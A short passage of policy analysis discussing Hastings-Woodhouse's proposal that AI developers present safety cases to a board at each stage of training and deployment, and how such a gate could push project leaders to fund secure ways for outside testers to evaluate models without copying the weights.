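Hastings-Woodhouse's most useful proposal for evaluators is to require technical staff to present a safety case to the board before training begins, after the first stage of training, before any internal use, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She accepts that nobody may be able to write a full safety case for much more advanced models, and concludes that the project would then have to pause.

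Under the usual arrangement, when a security officer refuses a tester's request, the tester's report has a gap and the project continues. If the project had to stop until its staff could show that the model was safe, the same refusal could delay all of its work. The project's leaders would then have a reason to pay for the interfaces, rooms and enclaves that let testers work without copying the weights. This would work only if the board rejected weak safety cases, even when it feared that a rival was ahead.
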